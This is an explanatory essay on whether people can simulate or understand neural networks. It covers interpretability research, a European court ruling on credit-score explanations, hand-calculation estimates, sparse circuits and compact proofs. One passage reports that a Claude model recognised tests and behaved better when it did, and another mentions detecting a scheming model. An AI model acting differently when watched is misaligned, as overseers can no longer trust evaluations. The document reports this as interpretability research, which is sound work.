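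A 20-level decision tree fits the definition well, even though any one path through it is easy to follow. The two-neuron network is far too small to fit it, yet someone could calculate its outputs by hand for hours without noticing that increasing x1 first raises the output and then lowers it.

This person lacks understanding as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe it in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which lets a person predict new cases and answer "what if" questions. Their example is a mechanic who knows that the radiator cools the engine fluid and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating. A novice driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. Both will stop the car, but only the mechanic can work out what to repair.

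Many computer scientists and some philosophers hold that understanding is compression, meaning that to understand some data is to have a shorter description of it. Queloz and Beckmann agree that the two are closely connected. With L for the length of a description, D for the data and M for a model, the model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D given M) < L(D)

The left side is the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model fails to predict. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion pass this test because they replaced two decades of observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. But copying Brahe's records in shorthand would also shorten them, and the copyist would understand the planets no better. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding produces compression but isn't the same thing.

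The two-neuron network supports their conclusion. Its seven parameters reproduce its answers exactly for any number of inputs, which is about as good as compression gets. A person can write those numbers down and use them correctly without having the mental model that Queloz and Beckmann describe. Someone who has worked out the two cases for x1 does have that model, and can say what will happen at x1 = 3 before doing any arithmetic.

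This person's advantage is smaller than it first appears, though. Queloz and Beckmann think people care about understanding mainly because it is a sign of robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar cases as well as routine ones. Anyone who can run the network can give its output in any unfamiliar case. Queloz and Beckmann accept that competence can have other sources, such as strength or practice, and a reliable written procedure seems to be another. But such a procedure doesn't help much with questions that take many runs to answer, such as which change would flip the result.

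The objection works well against Lipton's condition that a person can step through every calculation, which takes only patience and accuracy. It works less well against the other condition in the definition, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Someone who can hold all of Rudin's arrest rules in mind can easily see that they would no longer predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences if he were 24.

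### What a European court required

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a description of every step of a calculation counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, an administrative court in Vienna had ruled that the customer was entitled to the data behind the score and the formula that produced it, among other things. With those, the customer could have tried to redo the calculation.

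European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). One way to meet the requirement is to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result.

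So the court considered the two kinds of information that Slack and colleagues tested, the steps of the calculation and the effect of a change, and preferred the second. It was deciding what a company owes a customer, not defining interpretability. The ruling counts against long calculations, where a complete description is the least useful to the person who receives it, but not against small models. A full description of Rudin's arrest rules takes four lines, and a court might well find it concise and intelligible.

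A lender with a neural network could still comply fairly easily. It can quickly rerun the model with a higher income or one fewer missed payment and report what happens. The results of Barceló and colleagues suggest that it would be much harder to guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision.

### Checking a score

People don't always need to understand a model. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct before arguing about how much a small change in the client's record would matter. Checking the score takes only the inputs, the parameters and some arithmetic.

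Suppose a clerk types three bathrooms instead of one for the 726-square-foot apartment, and the apartment model values it at $1,516,000. The owner recalculates with one bathroom and gets $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $816,000. The owner finds the $700,000 error in four steps, without needing to know why a bathroom is worth $350,000 or how the researchers arrived at that weight.

If the apartment really has three bathrooms, the same check confirms the absurd price of $1,516,000. Recalculating can reveal a mistake in applying the model, but not a flaw in the model itself.

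One reply to this defence of simulatability is that if checking a score only requires carrying out the calculation, a computer can do it far faster and with fewer slips, even for a model with millions of weights. The lawyer needs access to the inputs and parameters, and a model small enough to work through by hand is a convenience. But a score that can be added up on paper is more useful than a large model with published weights to people who can't run the model themselves and have no reason to trust somebody else's program, probably including many defendants and some judges.

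Many companies won't publish their weights. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that a company that claims business secrecy can still have to give the information to an authority or a court, which must then weigh the interests on both sides. Officials may therefore be able to recalculate a score when the customer can't.

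## Whether a person could work through a large neural network as it is

The apartment owner could recheck a valuation in four steps, but rechecking a single token from a language model takes hundreds of millions, even if the model is tiny by current standards.

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. To produce one token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by some other number and adds the result to a running total. At five seconds per step, as before, that comes to ten seconds per parameter:

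124,000,000 × 10 seconds = 1.24 billion seconds, or about 39 years

The 39-year estimate assumes the person never sleeps, and it leaves out the calculations for every earlier token in the text. Each of those takes about 27 years rather than 39, because the person can skip the final step of scoring some 50,000 possible next tokens. With a ten-token prompt, the first token of the answer would take about 280 years. The 39-year calculation alone has about 250 million steps, and Slack and colleagues suspected that people start to struggle at around 100. Someone who made one mistake every million steps would make about 250 in total.

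Many newer models are far larger but don't use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Most of them sit in blocks called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few experts for each token. The model therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, and working through one token would take a person about 11,700 years.

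Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability concern the model's size, which the total parameter count reflects, and the work behind one prediction, which the active parameter count reflects. A natural test of size is how long a person would take just to read all the parameters. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English prose nonstop takes in about 4 billion bits a year. The table applies that speed to parameters of 16 bits each, which underestimates the time because columns of numbers are harder to read than prose.

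| | GPT-2, smallest version | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 124 million | 671 billion |
| Time to read them all once | 6 months | 2,700 years |
| Parameters active for one token | About 124 million | About 37 billion |
| Time to calculate one token | 39 years | 11,700 years |

Like a decision tree, DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of the model for each prediction. But it uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, while a 20-level tree uses only 20 of its about a million questions.

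### What would change the verdict

Lipton let "reasonable time" vary by several orders of magnitude. If the limit were raised from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 120,000 times as long, a person could work through about 720,000 parameters. At that rate, GPT-2 would still take 172 working years per token.

The estimate already assumes a calculator. On paper, multiplying two three-digit numbers and adding the result to a long total probably takes most people closer to a minute.

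A team would help much more. The neurons in a layer don't depend on one another, so people can divide the sums among themselves. A thousand people working eight hours a day would produce one GPT-2 token in about 43 days. DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 13 million people for one day. The result would be correct if everyone was careful, and it could settle a dispute about what the model outputs. But Lipton's definition is about a person who can take in the whole model, and each member of the team would have seen a thousandth of the sums or less, so they would know only that their own sums were right.

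A person could instead follow only one behaviour. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, mentions a well-known circuit, found in 2022, for one simple behaviour. It contains over two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the smallest GPT-2, a head has about 197,000 parameters, so applying two dozen of them once each would take a year and a half by hand. A smaller circuit could well be simulatable, though the model around it would not be. The person would have to trust that the rest of the network doesn't matter for that behaviour, because checking this means running the rest.

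If a computer could do all the steps, every model would be simulatable. Under a more interesting definition, the computer does the calculations and a person can inspect any of them, as researchers with access to a model's weights already can.

### The argument from compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording start from this position in arguing that large trained networks may never be understandable in the way their training code is. The argument goes roughly like this:

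1. Researchers already have a complete description of any trained network, in its weights and operations, and nobody feels that this amounts to understanding.
2. What is missing is compactness. A meaningful understanding needs a short description.
3. Some tasks have a short description. Three rules are enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a short way to judge a position in Go.
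4. Most of what a broadly capable system knows comes from the world, which is full of facts that don't follow from one another. So a short description of such a system that still works probably doesn't exist.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) concludes that a full list of a network's weight matrices generally shouldn't count as an algorithm, because an algorithm ought to be a succinct and intelligible description of a program.

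Lillicrap and Kording base the need for compactness mostly on how understanding feels to people who build these systems, and they allow that somebody may find another way. The limits of human memory are a firmer reason. Suzuki and Wang point out that the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A long description with a regular pattern is not an exception, because a short program can generate it. So if one person has to hold the whole description in mind, it has to be short.

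It is less clear what the description should cover. Bushnaq and colleagues, who look for simple pieces of a network's weights, note that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't the same as a short description of the calculation, which is what they ultimately want to understand. Two networks could need equally many parameters for a prediction but differ a lot in how easy their calculations are to explain. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a short description isn't sufficient either.

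The comparison between games is the weakest part of the argument. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the lack of a short description of Go partly to the number of possible games, which they put at more than 10^(10^48), or perhaps 10^1,600 counting only plausible ones. But a game can have a huge number of possible plays and a very short winning rule. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last stone wins. There are more than 10^2,600 ways to play, but the winning rule is to leave a multiple of four stones whenever possible. Better evidence that Go lacks a short description is that people have long been writing books of advice about it without capturing strong play. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that after learning any small number of them, a player still has a lot to gain from the rest.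 That seems plausible but is a conjecture.

When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress photo-classification networks below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could understand even the compressed versions.

Their example for the claim about knowledge of the world is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know similar things about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. At only 100 bytes per kind, that is 3 megabytes, not counting the megabyte or more that people know about their language.

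This makes a short and complete description of a language model very unlikely. Someone might still understand how the model works, because facts can be separate from the method of using them. For example, a person can understand how a telephone directory works without knowing any of the numbers. But a directory keeps its entries apart from the rules for looking them up, and a trained network may not.

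Suzuki and Wang proved a formal result in the same spirit. They measure how complicated an answer is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it from the question, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

−log(probability the model gives the right answer) + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

The explanation has to be completely faithful, so that a program could recover the model's probabilities from it. The more likely the model made the right answer, the less extra information someone with those probabilities needs to pick it out. The explanation and the extra information are enough to produce the answer, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. If the answers are complicated and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

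The inequality sets only a weak minimum on the length of an explanation. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so the right-hand side is never much greater than the length of the answer. For an answer of 1,000 characters, the minimum can't be much more than 1,000 characters, which anyone could read. The inequality is therefore far from proving that a language model needs billions of bits of explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment, and they leave explanations that are only partly faithful to future work.

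### Gases, and a language nobody has yet

Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison between a brain and a gas because brain cells, unlike atoms, aren't interchangeable. They accept that a rough summary of the brain could still be useful, for example in predicting eye movements, but they deny that a compact summary could do what the brain does in areas where the environment has no compact description.

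Researchers still use the comparison for artificial networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes statistical physics as a natural language for systems with many interacting parts. One result it reviews is that randomly initialised networks approach a Gaussian process, a well-understood mathematical object, as their layers become infinitely wide. Before training, the weights in a layer are like atoms, since the computer draws them all from the same distribution. Training then makes them differ in ways that hold what the network has learned. So statistical physics can be right about how networks typically behave while Lillicrap and Kording are right that it won't yield a short substitute for a particular network.

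PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) announces a research group at the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence. The group regards a trained network's individual weights as too irregular to reason about and its overall error as too coarse, so it is looking for statistics in between that reveal something about the mechanism. Its stated aim is to make confident and faithful statements about the network's internal computations. The statistics would not have to replace the network to do that, so the objection about gases doesn't rule it out.

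Lillicrap and Kording think somebody may yet find an intermediate language, but it would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training one.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks now disagree about how much of this work to attempt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated environments. It now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks.

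Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers found a pattern in its internal numbers that went with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the model to do this. A much more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal numbers into many hopefully readable features, did no better at the task. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its prediction that classifiers built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, for instance, mostly turned out to be false.

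A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that networks seem to have some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The team thinks that past successes came from the legible part and that there has been little progress on the rest. This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording said about Go. The team answers the objection that it is giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", but says that its real goal, making advanced AI go well, doesn't need near-complete understanding. It does not want everyone to stop reverse-engineering, and it can't rule out that more time and investment would make the ambitious goals achievable.

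Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, replied that the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing for two reasons. First, behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to fixing a program, where printing a few values gives scattered clues but a debugger that shows everything can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

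Gao also thinks that progress is measurable. Researchers can replace a network's internal numbers with the values that their explanations predict and see how much its performance suffers. Every technique currently scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the strictest. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, and to learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. The original GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, and computing one token by hand would take 37 years, so even the ambitious side isn't aiming for simulatability in Lipton's sense. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible.

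One commenter on Gao's post argues that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of that detail, and that no person can hold it all in their head. Requiring only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't help much, because to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If answers need only be more robust, not certain, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

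In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, responded to the debate with *AlgZoo*, a set of very small neural networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

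For ARC, understanding a network means being able to work out its accuracy concisely from its structure, without running it on samples. To explain a network with ten parameters, which handles lists of two numbers, ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, made four comparisons, and confirmed that two pairs of quantities were almost equal. It scored these checks at about 14, 4 and 22 bits of surprise respectively, and judged the total of 40 to be about as much information as training had used to select the network. Using this explanation, ARC predicted about one error in 13,000 cases, very close to the measured rate.

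The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. That takes about 2,900 multiplications and additions for one list, which a person could do in an eight-hour day. The network is therefore simulatable on a generous reading of "reasonable time". Researchers still couldn't fully explain it, even though they could run it as often as they liked. They worked out what five of the neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to be isolated in this way.

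ARC learned enough to build a network by hand for the same task. The handmade network has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. This is a small success by the test that Lillicrap and Kording set for an intermediate language, but people could already describe the task in a sentence. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, so a person can build a network that does a task without understanding another network that does it.

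ARC considers understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. Gao offers a possible way around this. The simplest circuits Gao describes have about half a dozen parts instead of two dozen attention heads, and they come from new networks that researchers trained to be simple from the start. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

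## Neural networks trained or rewritten so that people can follow them

Researchers can train a new neural network that is easier to follow, as Gao did, or look for an argument that shows what running an existing network many times would show, but in fewer steps. A person may be able to work through the result, but it isn't always the original network's own calculation.

### Training a network to resemble a small decision tree

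Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, started from Lipton's definition. They accepted that nobody can easily step through a network with even a few dozen neurons. But many networks can do a task about equally well, so they looked for one whose answers a small decision tree could reproduce.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the error on the training examples small. Wu and colleagues looked for weights that make this sum small:

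error on the training examples + λ × average path length

To find the path length, a program runs the network on a set of examples and fits a decision tree to the network's answers, whether or not they are correct. It then averages the number of questions on each example's path through the tree. The number λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and shorter paths during training. Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of questions in the tree because a person working through a prediction answers only the questions on one path.

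A tree with the single question "is x2 at least 2?" gives the same answer as the two-neuron network on seven of the eight inputs in the earlier simulation test, a fidelity of 87.5%. Adding a second question, "is x1 below 4?", for inputs that pass the first makes the tree match on all eight. Three inputs then take one question and five take two, so the average path length is 13/8, or about 1.6. The tree still differs from the network on other inputs. At (4, 3), the network's score is −2 + 5 − 2 = 1, so its answer is "yes", while the tree's is "no". The network's boundary between "yes" and "no" is slanted because it depends on x1 and x2 together, but each question in the tree concerns only one of them.

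Adding path length to the sum makes training harder. A training algorithm adjusts each weight according to whether a slight increase would make the sum larger or smaller. Changing the weight of 0.5 in the two-neuron network to 0.501 leaves all eight answers the same, and so the tree and its path length stay the same too. A bigger change may flip an answer, and then the tree can gain or lose a question. Path length is therefore flat almost everywhere, with occasional jumps, and gives the algorithm no slope to follow.

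Wu and colleagues got round this with a second, much smaller neural network that takes all of the first network's weights and estimates the average path length. The estimate does have a slope, so the training algorithm can use it in place of the true value. To train the second network, they recorded the main network's weights at successive stages and worked out the true path length for each. Early in training they had too few records, so they added random weights and weights from fresh starts. Later they dropped the oldest records, which no longer resembled the current network. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024), which applies the penalty to predictions about the stability of power grids, also warns that the second network can overfit so severely that it hardly estimates the path length at all.

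The main tests used networks that read a sequence step by step, such as the hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Other networks predicted how HIV treatment would go or picked out certain sounds in recorded speech. The resulting trees had paths of 25 questions or fewer, which take at most about two minutes to follow at five seconds per question. Among models with paths this short, networks that Wu and colleagues trained with the new penalty usually predicted better than both networks trained with the standard penalties on large weights and decision trees fitted directly to the data.

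A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because all its questions were about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, giving some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about what the records left out.

But the strange pattern may not have been in the network. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, and the tree for deaths in hospital agreed least. Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations therefore applies, since the odd branches may come from the 19% of cases where that tree and its network disagree. High fidelity can also be misleading when one answer is common. If a network predicts survival for 90% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival has a fidelity of 90%.

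The doctor follows a proxy model that gives a different answer from the network in 7% to 19% of cases. A computer can flag those cases by running both models. When the answers match, the doctor has a short calculation that reaches the network's answer in a different way.

Perfect fidelity would, as Rudin pointed out, remove the reason for having the network. The network can beat the tree only on cases where they disagree, so

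network's accuracy − tree's accuracy ≤ 1 − fidelity

If a small tree gives the same answer as the network on 93% of examples (a fidelity of 93%), the network can be at most seven percentage points more accurate than the tree. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, say that perfect fidelity is in some sense undesirable, because they hope the network will do better on examples that are hard for a small tree. Those examples justify keeping the network, but a person working through the tree isn't following the network on them. They also concede that there might be no tree with a fidelity of 95% that is small enough to work through.

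Wu and colleagues' remedy was to use several trees. Experts divide the inputs into regions that doctors already think about differently, such as surgical and cardiac patients, and each region gets its own tree. The penalty applies only to the region whose tree has the longest paths. When they penalised the total over all regions instead, training sometimes gave everyone in one region the same prediction, which kept the total penalty low but made the network useless there.

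Others have turned the two measures into a test for finished models. *Automated Testing of AI Models* (2021) describes a program that fits a decision tree to any classifier's answers and checks the tree's average path, longest path and fidelity against limits the user sets. A classifier can pass without having model-level simulatability, because the user only works through the tree.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn a model that combines many decision trees into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answers as the original. A person can work through that tree instead of the original model, though it may still be too big to take in.

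### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplified the network's own calculation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each grid of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

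Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a long, shared list of numbers called residual channels. In an ordinary model, a neuron can read from and write to every channel, so training may spread one idea over hundreds of them. A neuron with only a few connections can't read or write an idea spread that widely, and training tends to give it a more specific function.

To test whether this made the models easier to follow, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. In a third, it must choose the right way to add to a variable, which in Python depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

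For each task, the researchers then used a program to search for the smallest set of model parts that could still reach a target performance, usually equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The program switches parts off by freezing each at its average value over the training data, keeping both the error and the number of remaining parts as low as it can. The remaining parts form the circuit for that task. Its nodes are neurons, channels inside attention heads, and places where a layer reads or writes a residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them.

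Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. When Gao and colleagues deleted the circuit for a task and left the rest of the model intact, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in an early layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model is about to close the string, an attention head in a later layer multiplies a number at the current token, the query, by a number at each earlier token, the key. It then averages another set of numbers, the values, giving more weight to tokens with larger products. In this circuit, the query is constant, the key comes from the neuron that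 detects a quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds.

As an invented example, suppose the product is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The weight on the opening mark is then e^6/(e^6 + 9), or about 98%. If the value there is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs about +0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single one. A positive output makes the model favour a double mark, and a negative output makes it favour a single mark.

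Anyone with a calculator could work through the circuit in a few minutes, and it fits on a page, so it meets both of Lipton's conditions. Unlike Wu's trees, it also consists of the model's own weights. But it covers only one task, with the rest of the network frozen at its average. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to other parts of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

A person still can't follow the whole computation of a sparse model in a reasonable time. If the model has ten million nonzero weights, computing one token by hand would take about three years at ten seconds per weight. Some of the model's parts are also hard to understand. Gao and colleagues say that one idea is often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

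### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The circuit for brackets showed Gao and colleagues how the model tracks its depth inside nested lists, which running the model had not. Some channels are active at each opening bracket. An attention head averages this signal over all tokens in the text with equal weight, and the model uses the result as its measure of depth. Another head compares this measure with a threshold, and if it is high enough, the model closes two brackets instead of one.

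An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07. These numbers are invented too:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 2, correct |
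| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | 1, wrong |
| Short simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 2, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no part of it switched off. They also put unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list, and the model then closed two brackets when it should have closed one.

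People answered this kind of question badly in Slack and colleagues' experiment, where following one calculation often didn't help them predict the next. Here the researchers understood how the parts depended on one another and could name inputs on which the model would go wrong. A simulation test on ordinary short lists would probably have missed the problem.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't specific to sparse models. The dense models may average the brackets too, but making the same mistake is only weak evidence that they do.

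### What the sparse circuits cost

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about one researcher-day. The bracket circuit needed more tidying than the quotation-mark circuit. They merged parts of it that seemed to do the same job and rescaled two signals to make up for parts they had removed. They left another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the description, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without already having examples of the task.

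Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 16 times as many operations per second on solid blocks as on anything else. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones. In a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to train new models is a downside, but one they accept because the circuits are so clean.

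Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although widening a model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this limit and the high cost of training. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that nobody can describe simply, as Lillicrap and Kording expect.

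To avoid training a capable sparse model from scratch, Gao and colleagues tried pairing a sparse model with an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each layer's internal numbers from one model to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary. As with Wu's trees, a person using a bridge follows a proxy model, but this proxy has to match the dense model at every layer as well as in its answers.

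Researchers also disagree about whether a circuit shows what the sparse model does. The search looks for parts that do the task well while everything else is frozen at its average value, but those parts may behave differently when the rest of the model is running. A stricter check would replace each supposedly irrelevant part's average with any value the part takes on real text. Gao and colleagues found this check much harder to pass in early trials. They argue that the averages are good enough, partly because deleting a circuit ruins performance on its task. Deletion shows that the model needs those parts, but not that they work together as the diagram suggests. The successful predictions about brackets are better evidence, because Gao and colleagues made them about the whole model, but they cover only one of the 20 tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by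 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeats their main results but reports evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

### Fewer active neurons instead of fewer weights

Later researchers have used sparse weights for other purposes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for instance, mostly compares dense models with models in which 75% of the weights are zero, and treats the level of sparsity as one factor that may change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

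Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. Their main model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons and, at each token, sets all but the eight most active to zero. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then predict from that description alone whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing.

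The model gives "eat" a probability of 98% after the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". It keeps 95% of that probability when all but 11 of its neurons are switched off. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "for" and "something", others respond to a character's hunger, and others promote verbs, including "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues reversed the hunger signal and made it five times as strong, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search on 15 more examples. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

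Working through 12 neurons takes much more arithmetic than working through the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit. Each neuron in this model has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so 11 neurons involve 5,632 weights, or nearly 16 hours of work by hand. Korznikov and colleagues switched off only neurons, so a person would also have to calculate the output of all 40 attention heads. The circuit explains a single prediction, whereas Gao's circuits each cover a whole task. A person can follow a short explanation in terms of hunger and verbs, backed by experiments on the neurons, but that is closer to decomposability than to simulatability.

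The design may be easier to scale. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 would not reduce accuracy if the layers were made about 2.3 times as wide. They haven't shown that this holds for larger models or harder text.

### Proving how accurate a network is

A person may want to know how often a network is right, not just what it will do in one case. Running it on every possible input would answer this, but someone who understands the network can sometimes work it out in fewer steps.

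Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-neuron network are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and someone wants to know how often the answer is "yes". Running the network by hand on all 10,000 inputs would take 90,000 steps, or 125 hours at five seconds per step. Someone who has worked out the two formulas for the score can count the "yes" answers directly. When x1 is no greater than x2, the score is x2 + 0.5·x1 − 2, which is positive for all but four of the 5,050 inputs. When x1 is greater, the answer is "yes" only if x1 is at most 2·x2 − 2, which holds for 2,352 inputs. The total is 5,046 + 2,352 = 7,398, or 73.98%. This calculation fits on one page and is as conclusive as running the network on all 10,000 inputs.

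Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on real but tiny transformers. Each one reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough for a computer to check them all.

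The networks use a single attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the numbers are 50, 45, 45 and 45, the 50 gets about 99.4% of the weight. If they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, it gets only about 53%, so a network is most likely to go wrong when the other numbers are close to the largest.

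Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to check fewer cases. They proved that a network of this design gives the right answer for a list such as 12, 30, 50, 7 if it does so for simpler versions that keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7. There are far fewer of these simpler lists than possible lists. In shorter proofs, they grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the worst of them was present.

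Such assumptions shorten the proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Argument | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Check only the simple lists | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |
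| The same, without the averaging trick | About 2 million | 34.9% | About 8,000 |

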